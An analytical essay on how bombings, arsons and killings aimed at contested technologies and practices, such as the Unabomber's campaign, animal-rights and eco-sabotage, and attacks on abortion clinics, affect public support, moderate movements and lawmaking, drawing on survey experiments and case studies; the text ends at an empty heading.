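# How violent incidents change regulation and movements around contested technologies

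## Four campaigns of violence and how their effects can be judged

A contested technology is a technology or a medical or scientific practice that an organised movement wants restricted or stopped. Nearly everyone in such movements keeps to lobbying, lawsuits, boycotts and protest, but a few people have bombed, burned, threatened or killed. Their targets have included university scientists, animal laboratories, building firms, abortion clinics and, most recently, AI companies.

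Scholars and campaigners disagree about the effects of these attacks. Many expect violence to discredit the cause and win the industry new legal protection. Others point out that frightened people leave their jobs, and that a movement's moderates can look more reasonable beside its extremists. These claims are compatible because they concern different effects, and much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish them. Most of the evidence comes from four campaigns, mainly from their years in the United States.

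### The four campaigns

Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, ran a one-man bombing campaign in the United States from 1978 through 1995. *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (Fleming, 2024), a study of his papers, reports that he killed three people and injured 23 others. He targeted scientists and business executives, and he opposed industrial technology as a whole. In September 1995 *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* jointly published his 35,000-word manifesto, and the FBI arrested him the next year. It is hard to name a lawful movement that shared his concern. Some writers and scholars were critical of technology, and many people grouped him with environmentalists, although Fleming concludes that his motives were anti-technological rather than ecological. Because he acted alone, any damage he did to a cause fell on people who had no part in his campaign.

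The attacks on animal research began in Britain. According to *Examining Extremism*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, the activist Ronnie Lee founded the Animal Liberation Front in 1976 as a name that anyone willing to break the law against businesses that use animals could adopt. Activists released two dolphins from a University of Hawaii laboratory in 1977, and the Front's American branch raided New York University's medical centre in 1979. At the end of the 1990s a second British group, Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, set out to close one testing company, Huntingdon Life Sciences, partly by putting pressure on the firms that did business with it. CSIS counts 82 attacks and plots by animal-rights extremists in the United States between January 1994 and January 2021, none of which killed anyone. The lawful groups are animal-welfare societies, which want animals to be treated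 better, and animal-rights organisations, which want the use of animals to end.

Eco-sabotage is deliberate damage to property for environmental reasons, without intent to injure people. Its best-known practitioners called themselves the Earth Liberation Front, a name that former members of the direct-action group Earth First! adopted in Britain in 1992. American newspapers took notice in October 1998, when the Front claimed responsibility for a large fire at a ski resort in Vail, Colorado. The sociologist Colin Beck, in *On the Radical Cusp*, lists 84 incidents in the United States from 1998 to 2005, of which 65 were arsons or attempted arsons, mostly against businesses such as builders, car dealers and logging companies. The fires killed no one. The lawful environmental movement was far larger than any underground group.

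The two underground networks overlapped. START's *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks by Environmental and Animal Rights* (2013), from a research consortium at the University of Maryland, attributes 55% of 239 American arsons and bombings between 1995 and 2010 to the Earth Liberation Front and 45% to the Animal Liberation Front, though some could be attributed to either group. CSIS attributes 20 fires and $40 million of damage from 1996 through 2001 to one animal-rights cell, and lists a ski resort, evidently Vail, among the cell's targets.

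Of the four campaigns, attacks on abortion providers have killed the most people. The Supreme Court legalised abortion across the United States in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. The National Abortion Federation, the providers' association, dates the first clinic arson to 1976 and a series of bombings to 1978. The killings began in March 1993, when Michael Griffin shot dead David Gunn, a doctor in Pensacola, Florida. The federation's *2024 Violence & Disruption Report* lists 11 murders, 26 attempted murders, 42 bombings and 203 arsons since 1977. Four of the dead were doctors and two were police officers. Seven of the 11 died between March 1993 and October 1998. The federation is a party to the dispute, but it has reason to think its counts of lesser incidents are too low, because some clinics do not belong to it and some members send in no reports. The lawful counterpart to this violence is the anti-abortion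 movement, which campaigned against *Roe v. Wade* for decades until the Court overturned it in 2022.

Abortion is a medical practice, and the comparison with it is limited because its opponents object mainly on moral grounds. They believe it kills a human being, so no safety standard would satisfy them, though a standard can partly address a fear of accidents. Many Americans also had firm religious or political views on abortion before the shootings began, so an attack had less room to change minds than one aimed at an unfamiliar technology. And until 2022, the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution prevented legislatures from banning abortion outright, however they viewed the violence. The case is much more useful for studying the effects of fear, because doctors and their staff had to decide whether to keep working at some real risk to their lives. Animal research resembles abortion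 in that the core objection is moral, though many of its critics would accept stricter rules as a partial gain.

### Harm to people and damage to property

The four campaigns differ most in how much they hurt people. Michael Loadenthal, a scholar of political violence, compiled what he regards as the largest public dataset on environmental and animal-rights incidents. Fleming cites his count of 11,562 illegal incidents from 1973 through 2010, of which four were fatal, or about one in 2,900. Kaczynski committed three of the four. The other was the 2002 murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal-rights activist, who said he had acted to protect Muslims. In *Contemporary Questions on Eco-terrorism* (2018), an interview in Fletcher Security Review, Loadenthal gives a much higher total for his master dataset, more than 27,100 incidents over 38 years. Deaths are a tiny share of either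 total, and arguably none of them should be attributed to environmentalism or animal rights. Fleming does not call this an absolute rule, because the Unabomber case led him to other plausible exceptions.

A second dataset, from *Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, LaFree and Dugan, 2012), covers only the United States. It contains 1,069 incidents between 1970 and 2007, drawn from more than 2,200 records in twelve sources after duplicates were removed. Ten incidents injured someone, and one was fatal. In February 1990, a month after threats against veterinary deans, someone shot dead Hyram Kitchen, dean of the University of Tennessee's veterinary school. Federal investigators lacked the evidence to blame animal-rights activists. Deaths are very rare in both this dataset and Loadenthal's, but the two differ on which deaths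 they include. This one omits Kaczynski's killings, and Loadenthal's four deaths do not include Kitchen's.

Averages across both movements hide a difference in how often they targeted people. Carson and colleagues found that 158 of 600 animal-rights incidents did so (26.3%), compared with 21 of 391 environmental ones (5.4%). They describe the animal-rights groups as more than five times likelier to target people, though the ratio of the two percentages is slightly under five. The category is broad, including a bomb threat against a researcher's home as well as glued locks and a tofu pie in the face. Its share of all incidents rose from 8.6% in 1997 to almost half in 2005, even as the total was falling.

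Property damage resulted from 69% of incidents. Fewer than a quarter of the damaging incidents had a recorded dollar figure, and those losses totaled more than $194 million, including about $50 million from a single fire at a San Diego condominium complex. The dataset has a known slant. One of its main sources, the Foundation for Biomedical Research, had helped get a federal law against such attacks passed, and minor vandalism is probably missing.

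### The dispute over "ecoterrorism"

Whether a fire in an empty building counts as terrorism depends on the definition. Many American law enforcement agencies have used a broad one that, as Fleming notes, includes illegal force against property as well as people if the aim is political or social. The Global Terrorism Database, a standard academic source, requires that the attacker work through fear, coercion or intimidation. Carson and colleagues applied that test and classed 17% of their incidents as terrorist. In practice, the classification often depended on whether the attack permanently damaged property.

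Sivan Hirsch-Hoefler and Cas Mudde, in Good Authority's *Ecoterrorism* (2014), set a stricter test for terrorism, under which the act must make some part of the population afraid for its physical safety. They had counted 5,578 crimes by animal-rights activists worldwide from 2003 to 2010, none of them assassinations, and they estimate that under 10% of the wider movement's crimes would qualify. In one of their examples, activists in Argentina burned a dog pound's truck at night, away from any home, which was not terrorism under this test. In another, activists in Sweden burned a fur trader's car outside the trader's house and left a message calling it a warning, which comes much closer.

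Beck, by contrast, argues that clandestine eco-sabotage fits several social-science definitions of terrorism. The saboteurs act in secret, outside ordinary politics, and hope to influence companies other than the one they burn. Loadenthal replies in the Fletcher Security Review interview that they aim to impose costs and seldom to spread terror. He is open about his sympathies, and says that scholars who adopt the government's vocabulary have sympathies too. The two sides disagree about whether pressure on third parties is enough to count as terrorism or whether it has to work through fear of physical harm. The narrower test, which requires that fear, is more useful for judging consequences, because a laboratory worker who fears for her children may respond very differently from a firm that has lost an insured warehouse.

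The choice also changes the counts a great deal. Beck cites earlier estimates ranging from 100 major incidents since 1980, in a newspaper investigation, to more than 1,400 between 1993 and 2003, in a search of news wires. His own list has 84. Politics also affects the choice. Hirsch-Hoefler and Mudde note in Good Authority that officials and academics rarely called the radical anti-abortion movement terrorist, although it had killed people and the animal-rights activists in their data had not.

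### Three outcomes

An attack might change the standing of the concern behind it, meaning how many people share that concern and whether politicians and journalists treat it as respectable. Polls, membership numbers and public figures' willingness to associate with the movement each capture part of this. An attack might also change the strength of the industry, which can be judged by how many clinics or laboratories remain open, whether they can hire staff and get insurance, and how much money they attract. These effects are separate, since an industry can lose staff to fear in the same year that the public turns against its attackers.

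The third outcome is law, which takes two forms that people often confuse. A target-protection law punishes people for attacking or obstructing a particular kind of business, clinic or facility. Substantive regulation sets rules for the contested practice, such as standards for animal experiments or duties on AI developers. Violence that leads to new laws may therefore be a defeat or a victory for the attackers, depending on which form the laws take. A movement that wants experiments restricted gains nothing from longer sentences for arson, and may be harmed if police use the new law against protesters.

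### From an attack to its effects

Most people learn of an attack through the news. Some people's disgust with the attacker will spread to everyone who shares the attacker's view, and if support for the cause falls or sympathy for its opponents rises, the violence has backfired. Publicity can also bring a neglected concern to people who had never heard of it. Researchers call the part of a movement with the most extreme tactics or demands its radical flank, and the radical flank effect is how that part helps or harms the moderates. The effect is positive if officials prefer to deal with moderates once they have seen the radical alternative. Opinion experiments can test some of these effects on the public, though a change in survey answers may not change how legislators vote.

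Feeling safe matters more to the targets than news coverage does. They may resign, close, hire guards or carry on out of defiance. Security costs fall hardest on small organisations, so a campaign can push work from independent clinics or minor laboratories to bigger ones without reducing the total much. Protecting some sites can also send attackers to easier targets. A count taken at one site will miss both forms of displacement. Activists can also follow a service when it moves. The National Abortion Federation reports that since the state bans of 2022, some anti-abortion activists have travelled or moved to states where clinics remain open.

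Legislators tend to respond to focusing events, which are sudden, widely reported events that push an issue onto the political agenda. One was Gunn's murder, which according to the National Abortion Federation led Congress to pass a 1994 law against violence and obstruction at clinics. In a smaller case, a spike in a tree severely injured the timber worker George Alexander in May 1987. Carson and colleagues trace a clause against tree-spiking in a 1988 federal act to his injury. Both laws protected the targets of the attacks, and neither changed the rules for abortion or logging. One likely reason is that legislators can agree to punish an attack without agreeing on the concern behind it, which they would have to do to regulate the practice.

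Even limited police work can have a large effect, because there are few attackers. START found 59 offenders behind 147 environmental and animal-rights offences between 1995 and 2010, so a few arrests could remove a large share of the activity. Investigations also affect people who have done nothing illegal. When Carson and colleagues sought activists to interview in a north-eastern city, many were afraid that describing even their lawful work would get them into trouble.

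The 25 who did talk give some idea of how violence affects the movement from within. Many believed that violence made the cause look crazy or dangerous, and they avoided people who courted arrest, though a few admired such people. The sample was small, mostly young and not random, but the interviews are evidence that lawful activists expect violence to backfire and act on that expectation. This can split a movement even if the public hardly notices.

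### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Any claim about the effect of violence depends on an assumption about what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that, so the usual substitute is to compare the period before an attack with the period after.

The first difficulty in judging these effects is timing, because violence may come when a movement is already losing. The National Abortion Federation says that extremists turned to murder in the early 1990s after concluding that nothing else would stop abortion. Clinics had by then operated legally for almost twenty years. If people use violence because lawful politics has failed them, their cause will probably do badly afterwards whether or not the violence hurt it. Conversely, a rising movement can produce both violence and reform without the violence having caused the reform.

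Attacks also usually decline after an unusually bad year, even without intervention. Legislatures tend to act after bad years, so a new law often gets the credit for a decline that was coming anyway. Incidents in the dataset of Carson and colleagues peaked at 159 in 2001 and had dropped 79% by 2007. CSIS offers the federal Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act of 2006 and FBI investigations as explanations for the decline in animal-rights attacks, but dates the sharp part of that decline to 2004. The investigations may have contributed a good deal to that sharp drop, but the act came too late to have caused it. Findings also depend on the statistical method. Carson (2010) studied what followed new laws and found more attacks using one technique, but a lower hazard of attack (the chance of another one at any given moment) using a second.

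A fall in attacks can mean that protection worked, but it can also result from other events, including the loss of potential targets. The National Abortion Federation says that anti-abortion violence dropped by 30% after the 1994 law. The law may well have caused much of that drop, but prosecutors were also winning more convictions in those years, and ten of the 11 murders came after the one that prompted the law. More recently, the federation recorded fewer obstructions than in earlier years and attributed the decline mainly to clinics closing under state bans.

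An invented example shows how much these problems can matter. Suppose that 48% of the public in one country favours strict limits on a technology. A bomber attacks a laboratory, and a year later the figure is 40%. The before-and-after estimate is a loss of 8 points. But support had already been slipping by 3 points a year since the movement lost a court case, and during the same year the industry released a popular medicine. In a neighbouring country with the same earlier decline, the same medicine and no bombing, support fell by 5 points. If the first country would have followed its neighbour, support there would have stood at 43% without the attack, and the bombing accounts for the remaining 3 points:

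(40 − 48) − (change of −5 in the neighbouring country) = −3

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It depends on the assumption that the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the bombing. If the neighbours watched the bombing on television, their 5-point fall would include some of its effect, and the 3-point estimate would be too small. This is a serious problem for famous crimes. People across the United States read about the Unabomber, so there is no unaffected American public to use as a comparison.

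## How attacks change public support for a cause

When researchers have no unaffected public to compare with, they can create a comparison group through an experiment. They write a violent and a peaceful version of a news story about a protest and randomly assign several hundred people to read one or the other. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the readers' answers afterwards comes from the violence in the story. Most research on violence and public opinion uses experiments of this kind. A few surveys add evidence from real violence that broke out while interviews were still under way.

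An attack can change public support for the attackers, for moderate groups with the same aim, for the policy both of them want, and for their opponents. The same attack can raise support for some of these and lower it for others.

### From violence to lost support

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2018) argue in *Does Violent Protest Backfire* that a group loses support when it uses violence because onlookers judge it less reasonable. In their account, most people think of themselves as reasonable, so they feel they have less in common with the violent group, and people seldom support groups they do not identify with. They add that the group's opponents may gain support simply by opposing people who are behaving badly.

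The three researchers tested this on a case where the victims were likely to get little sympathy. They had 800 people, recruited online, read one of four accounts of a white nationalist protest and an anti-racist counter-protest. The accounts mixed real events from August 2017 with invented ones, according to Stanford News' *Violence by protesters can lead the public to support them less* (2018). In one account both sides stayed peaceful, and in the others the anti-racists, the white nationalists or both used violence. In the accounts where the anti-racists were violent, they knocked a man over, kicked him on the ground and used pepper spray.

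Readers of the version in which only the anti-racists were violent found them less reasonable, and identified with and supported them less. They also expressed more support for the white nationalists. Violence by the white nationalists had no comparable effect on readers' opinions of them, apparently because most readers already thought the group about as unreasonable as it could be. Republicans, who started with less negative views of the white nationalists, did think less of them when they were violent.

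Because a group can only lose a good reputation if it has one, a well-liked movement should have the most to lose from violence by its own members, and a despised opponent may benefit from provoking them. *Political Violence and Antisystem Voting* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Italian voting after the 1919 election. The Fascist vote rose and the Socialist vote fell in municipalities that had seen violence, whether the far left or the far right had committed it. Voter intimidation, which opinion experiments leave out, may explain part of that result.

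The effect on support for the policy is less clear than the effect on support for the group. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) ran six studies of extreme protest. In five of them, participants became less supportive of the movement's central cause, and the drop was largely independent of their prior views on the issue. Later experiments, two of them by Willer and Feinberg, found no change in support for the policy.

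### How moderates can gain

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the idea of a radical flank effect in 1984, in a study of who funded the American civil rights movement between 1957 and 1970. He found that moderate organisations such as the NAACP received more money from white donors, according to a summary by Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest. This contradicted the common assumption that radical black organisations had caused a white backlash. However, donations to moderates don't show what the wider public thought of them or of civil rights laws.

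Psychologists have long known of two opposite habits of judgement that could apply here. In a contrast effect, people compare one group with another, so a lobbying group seems milder after they read about a group that smashes windows. In assimilation, a bad impression of one group spreads to the other, or guilt by association. A positive radical flank effect occurs only if contrast outweighs assimilation.

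Studies of real campaigns have not settled whether violence helps a cause more than it hurts it. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared mass nonviolent campaigns across countries, with and without a simultaneous armed movement, and found no significant overall effect on success, according to a review of the field in *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024). That average may hide positive and negative effects that cancel out. Muñoz and Anduiza (2019), in *If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd*, read the same work as evidence of short-term advantages and long-term disadvantages, partly because violence invites repression, which makes joining riskier. Case (2021), in *Molotov Cocktails to Mass Marches*, objects that statistical work in this field falsely divides action into violent and nonviolent. Chenoweth and Schock's comparison is also a weak guide to campaigns against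 contested technologies, because an insurgency against a government is very different from a few arsonists attacking laboratories.

Cause and effect are hard to separate in such comparisons. Radicals may turn to violence because a moderate rival is getting all the attention, which would make it look as if the violence had helped the moderates. To avoid this problem, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. They also separated radical tactics from a radical agenda, since the two usually go together.

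In the first experiment, 1,116 participants read about two animal rights organisations. Depending on the version, the first organisation wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all human use of animals, and it used either peaceful marches or radical tactics. In the radical version, its activists blocked traffic, poured animal blood over delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone read the same description of the second organisation, a moderate group that held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty.

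In the first experiment, on animal welfare, radical tactics cut support for the organisation that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale and raised support for a moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25. The radicals lost about four times as much support as the moderates gained. The first organisation's agenda strongly affected its own popularity but did not affect support for the moderates. The second experiment, with 1,656 participants, used two climate groups, and the radical one damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100. Support for animal-welfare measures and climate policies did not change in either experiment, and Republicans reacted to the radicals much as Democrats did.

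Simpson and colleagues point out that their design favours contrast, because participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other. With a longer gap, the bad impression of the radicals might have spread to the moderates instead. There is a hint of this in the second experiment, where radical tactics made people think that others approved of the moderates, which raised their own support for the moderates. Once the researchers adjusted for that, the remaining effect of the radicals on support for the moderates was negative. The experiments also leave some doubt about whether identifying with a group leads people to support it, since the support may come first.

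### The arithmetic of one experiment

Dasch and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions. In their first study, 485 British participants read about two student groups protesting against a university's decision to offer less environmentally friendly food. The descriptions varied: both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or the larger was peaceful and the smaller violent. When violent, the smaller group harassed people who would not sign a petition and held a demonstration at which a security guard was injured. The table gives average support on a scale from 1 to 7, and its last row is the unweighted average of the two groups.

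| | Both peaceful | Larger peaceful, smaller violent | Both violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 3.36 | 4.12 | 2.57 |
| Smaller group | 3.36 | 1.86 | 2.07 |
| Average of the two | 3.36 | 2.99 | 2.32 |

The larger group behaved identically in the first two columns, so its gain of 0.76 points is the radical flank effect. To compare it with results on other scales, researchers divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. Here that was about 1.51:

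(4.12 − 3.36) / 1.51 ≈ 0.50

By convention this is a medium-sized effect. The same calculation gives a small effect, about 0.14, for each of the two experiments by Simpson and colleagues.

Meanwhile the smaller group lost 1.50 points by turning violent. Whether the movement as a whole came out ahead depends on how much each group matters to it. If the moderates account for a share *w* of its members or donors, gains and losses balance when

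0.76*w* = 1.50(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* ≈ 0.66. On this crude measure, the smaller group's violence pays only if the moderates make up more than about two-thirds of the movement. Many real radical flanks are much smaller than a third, so a net gain is conceivable, provided the moderates' increase is real.

That proviso mattered in a second study, in which 455 Americans read about two groups that wanted a county to ban fracking. The violent group rioted, vandalised the mayor's house and destroyed company property. Support for the moderates went from 3.56 to 3.83, a difference small enough to be chance, though people who already sympathised with environmentalism did support them more. Support for the radicals fell from 3.54 to 1.91 when the other group was peaceful, but was 2.70 when the other group was also violent. Repeating the earlier calculation with these figures raises the break-even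 share to about 86%.

Dasch and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that the two groups had once been a single organisation in the American story but had no shared past in the British one. If this is right, even a former connection can deprive moderates of much of the benefit.

A later student replication did not find the British result. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, gave two of the three versions to 127 Americans and found an effect of 0.03 (p = 0.86), with a rough 95% range of −0.3 to 0.4. Kane's sample was less conservative and had fewer women, and the two groups happened to differ in education. The replication was large enough to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, but detecting an effect of 0.14 with the same reliability would take about 1,600 people. The British figure therefore looks too high, while the smaller gains that Simpson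 and colleagues measured remain plausible.

### When people judge the movement as a whole

All these participants read a paragraph on each of two groups with different names. Outside an experiment, people may know only that "the protesters" rioted. In May 2016, Muñoz and Anduiza were surveying 1,500 Barcelona residents when Catalan police evicted squatters from a former bank branch. Four nights of rioting followed, with burning barricades and dozens of injuries. The squat had links to 15M, a popular and generally nonviolent movement against austerity, and one of the movement's neighbourhood chapters met there.

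Interviewers spoke to 771 people before the riots and 729 afterwards. Among those who gave an opinion, support for 15M fell from 65% to 55%. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, Muñoz and Anduiza estimated the drop at about 12 percentage points. The drop was larger in the district where the riots took place, and support for unrelated movements did not change.

The loss of support depended heavily on people's earlier sympathies, which the researchers inferred from their votes in 2015. Support fell by 6.8 points among voters for the party closest to 15M. Committed supporters like these tend to hear and accept the movement's explanation of the violence. Support fell most, by 15.5 points, among voters for centre-left parties, whom the researchers treated as weak supporters, and among people who had not voted. These are the people a growing movement most needs to win over. Among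 opponents, support fell by 13 points from an already low level.

The estimate covers the whole episode, including the eviction, the police response and the politicians' statements, and no statistical adjustment can separate the rioting from the rest. Muñoz and Anduiza found no drop in support when they compared only the two days before with the two days after. A clear drop appeared only when they included at least five days on each side. This timing supports reading the estimate as the effect of the whole episode, because people seem to have changed their minds as they heard the riots discussed.

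The Barcelona interviewers asked about the movement as a whole, so respondents could not express a preference for its moderates. This may be the main reason the result differs so much from the experiments on radical flanks. A German experiment is consistent with this. In *Extremist Beliefs, Violent Tactics, or Both*, Joly presented a nationally representative sample with protests against COVID-19 restrictions. A violent faction worsened people's feelings about the protesters in general and increased support for banning their next demonstration. A faction's far-right beliefs had no significant effect, whether or not the faction was also violent. Tactics mattered more than beliefs, as Simpson and colleagues had also found, but in Joly's experiment the violence hurt opinion of all the protesters.

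Other evidence from real events is mixed, and the results again depend partly on the outcome measured. Ben Farrer and Graig Klein, cited by Dasch and colleagues, found that the American Green Party won fewer votes where environmental sabotage had occurred nearby. Omar Wasow found that violent protest in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Republicans. Yet during the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020, conservatives tended to support the protesters' policy goals more when nearby protests had mixed peaceful and violent tactics. Policy views and party votes may not change together, because a voter can accept that a complaint is justified and still vote against the people who make it.

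### The limits of evidence from road blockades

Campaigners who think radical tactics help often cite a survey about Just Stop Oil, a British climate group. For a week in November 2022, its activists climbed the gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab had the polling firm YouGov question the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

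Support for climate policies also rose, but Social Change Lab attributes this mainly to COP27, the United Nations climate conference held at the same time. People more aware of Just Stop Oil were slightly less supportive of climate policies, though this could be chance (p = 0.19). The conference might also explain the gain for Friends of the Earth, since people who followed climate news that fortnight would have heard more about climate issues and groups in general. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil would then also have gone with greater support for climate policies, which it did not. This is reasonable, but the survey had no comparison group of people unaffected by the blockade.

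Even if the gain was real, it is poor evidence about violence, because the blockade made drivers late and angry but no one attacked them. The public's view of such protests also seems less likely to affect support for the cause than its view of violence. In *Worth the Risk*, Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) had about 1,700 Germans read about climate activists who either demonstrated in a park or blocked the road beside it. Readers disliked the blockade, but it had no significant effect on their support for the activists' demands. The sample was not representative and was already sympathetic, rating the protest in the park 8 out of 11.

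Blockades are also easier for moderates to deal with than killings. Friends of the Earth could disagree with Just Stop Oil's methods without having to explain a death, and critics would have struggled to portray it as complicit in anything worse than traffic disruption. After a killing, opponents have much more reason to look for links between moderates and the attacker, and their claims can do moderates much more damage if people believe them.

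### Blame after the Capitol attack

On January 6, 2021, supporters of Donald Trump stormed the United States Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. In *Does political violence backfire in mature democracies*, Krakowski and Morales (2025) used the difference-in-differences method to study how Twitter users responded to posts by members of Congress before and after the attack. Engagement with Republicans' posts fell relative to Democrats', with the steepest relative fall among Republicans close to Trump. Krakowski and Morales conclude that people punish politicians who condone violence or whom they hold responsible for it.

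Because the measure compares the parties, it cannot separate a loss for Republicans from a gain for Democrats, and engagement on Twitter is only loosely related to votes. Changes in users' Twitter biographies give more direct evidence of a loss. *Do Violent Protests Affect Expressions of Party Identity*, by Gregory Eady, Frederik Hjorth and Peter Thisted Dinesen, reports that many users removed references to Trump or the Republican Party after the attack and did not restore them in the following weeks. The study tracked 117,000 users, according to Political Science Now's *How Do Americans Respond to Partisan Political Violence*. The attack may also have hurt far-right parties in other countries, which had no part in it. *The spillover of the US Capitol insurrection* links it to lower expressed support for those parties.

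As in Barcelona, some supporters hardly changed their views. *Racial insecurity helped shield Trump from Republican backlash after Capitol riot* (Dolan, 2025) describes research finding that many white Republicans who believed that white Americans suffer discrimination did not reduce their support for Trump. Krakowski and Morales see signs of longer-term electoral damage, but evidently not enough to prevent Trump from winning the presidency again in 2024.

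### The killing of a health-insurance executive

On December 4, 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a Manhattan street. Police arrested Luigi Mangione five days later. They found writings about the health-insurance industry among his belongings (Gibbs, 2026, *Luigi Mangione faces deadline exactly two years after Brian Thompson shot*). Mangione pleaded guilty to two federal stalking charges in August 2026. A federal judge is due to sentence him on December 18, while his lawyers try to have a separate New York prosecution dismissed (Miller, 2026, *Luigi Mangione returns to court this month*).

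Many people condemned the murder, but others celebrated Mangione online as a folk hero. *Killing with Applause* (2024), a brief by the Network Contagion Research Institute, warned of a "permission structure" in which social media amplified approval of murder and made it seem normal. However, social media posts are weak evidence of what the wider public thought, because they come only from people who chose to comment.

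Better evidence comes from a survey that was already under way. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *Partisan Differences in Support for Political Violence*, had been questioning a new random group of Americans every other day. According to Dolan (2026), in *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence*, the first wave had 3,100 respondents, and 2,479 of them took part in the second, which ran from November 6 to December 17. They read about a fictional attack in which a man beat a political opponent with a baseball bat after an argument. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they could support or justify the attack, whether the victim's side had provoked it and whether the attacker should face charges.

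Attitudes toward violence changed little across the whole sample. Immediately after the killing, Democrats became slightly less tolerant of violence against Republicans, as the backfire theory predicts, but after the arrest they became more tolerant of it. Vargiu and Nai attribute the reversal to the story that formed around Mangione after he was identified. They did not record which respondents had seen that story, so their explanation rests on the timing of the change, and the survey ended only eight days after the arrest. Vargiu also warns against concluding that Democrats are especially violent, since earlier research suggests that people on the left are on average less inclined to aggression.

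The baseball-bat story measures tolerance of partisan violence, which is not one of the four outcomes. Vargiu and Nai did not measure whether the murder made people more sympathetic to insurers or more supportive of health-care reform, so their results don't show whether it helped the reform movement.

Larger surveys found no general rise in tolerance. UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026) reports broadly stable attitudes between mid-2024 and mid-2025, with a large majority still rejecting political violence. Brookings' *What the No Kings Day protest reveals about support for political violence in America* (2025) puts overall support at 21% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, but support rose to 26% among left-leaning Americans and fell to 17% among right-leaning ones. The murder may have contributed to these shifts, but Trump's return to office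 in between is at least as likely a cause.

### From invented stories to real killings

The most serious acts in the experiments on protest groups were riots, beatings and the burning of cars, and none involved a death. PsyPost's *Voters from both parties largely agree* reports that when Americans choose a punishment for political violence, the seriousness of the act matters more to them than the attacker's politics. A murder should therefore reduce support for the attackers more than a brawl does, but these experiments could barely have measured the difference, because the violent British student group's rating had already fallen to 1.86 on a scale whose lowest point is 1.

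Invented stories also tend to use victims readers have no strong feelings about. Good Authority's *Here's new evidence on American support for political violence* describes research by Scott Clifford and colleagues, who found that people reject partisan violence in general but are more willing to endorse it against the individual they think is doing the country the most harm. In another experiment, *Mind the gap*, strong partisans were nearly three times as likely to justify violence against the other party as against their own. Violence does less to make a movement seem unreasonable if the audience already hates the target. Thompson's industry was very unpopular, and people would probably respond differently to an attack on a well-liked scientist or doctor.

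Participants in the experiments also answered within minutes, and later reactions can differ in direction as well as size. In Barcelona the drop in support took several days to appear, and after Thompson's murder the attitudes of Democrats changed direction within two weeks. There is also little evidence on how long the effects last. Muñoz and Anduiza saw no recovery before their fieldwork ended, but it ended only about two weeks after the riots.

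Real attacks also start an argument about who is responsible. Simpson and colleagues expect moderates to gain more support if they publicly distance themselves from the radicals, and to gain less or even lose support if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are the same. Their participants heard neither argument. They also did not belong to the side under attack, which may become more united. After a gunman tried to kill Trump in July 2024, Republicans felt more united and became less inclined to support violence against Democrats, according to PsyPost's *Trump assassination attempt lowered Republican support for violence and boosted party unity*.

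The loss of support for the attackers is the result most likely to hold after a real killing, at least where the victim is not widely hated and the attackers had some public standing to lose. The gain for moderates is much less certain. It was small even when participants saw two clearly separate groups and no one accused the moderates of anything, and both conditions are unlikely after a murder. The research is even harder to apply to a lone killer, because the experiments all concern groups. Someone like the Unabomber has no organisation for the public to reject, so the effect on his cause depends heavily on whom politicians and journalists associate with him.

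## How the Unabomber's crimes were used against critics of technology

Until the early 1990s, Kaczynski sent or placed his bombs without explanation, according to Times Higher Education's *Not just a degree but despair, damage and death, too*, so nobody who wrote against technology had to answer for him. In 1995, he demanded an audience for his reasons. The case then followed the usual course of guilt by association, in which an attacker publishes his reasons, opponents point to lawful critics who have said similar things, and the critics have to explain how they differ from him.

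### How a threat got the manifesto published

On April 20, 1995, the day after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, Kaczynski mailed four letters and a bomb, which killed the timber-industry executive Gilbert Murray a few days later. In one letter, he offered to stop trying to kill people if *The New York Times* or another widely read publication printed his manuscript, though he reserved the right to destroy property. The manuscript reached the newspapers in late June with a three-month deadline, and he wanted them to print three annual sequels as well.

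*Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand* (McFadden, 1995) describes how the two papers gave in to the Unabomber's demand that they publish his text. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh recommended publication for public safety reasons. The *Post*'s publisher said neither paper had any journalistic reason to print the text. On September 19 the *Post* ran all 35,000 words in a separate section, and the *Times* shared the cost. Some media analysts feared that other violent groups would make similar demands. *Times* publisher Arthur Sulzberger answered that the case was unique because of the bomber's 17-year record of violence.

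*Putting the World on Hold* (Powers, 1995) reports that the papers printed 850,000 copies of the manifesto. Powers thought that terrorists win attention, but found it hard to name a terrorist campaign that had achieved a lasting political victory. Kaczynski claimed only that violence had got him read, writing in the manifesto that publishers would probably have turned him down without it. Publication also ended his campaign, because his brother David noticed that the text resembled some old family papers. *Unabomber Arrested* (Maclean's, 1996) reports that by January 1996 the family had consulted a lawyer, who alerted the FBI.

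### What Kaczynski argued

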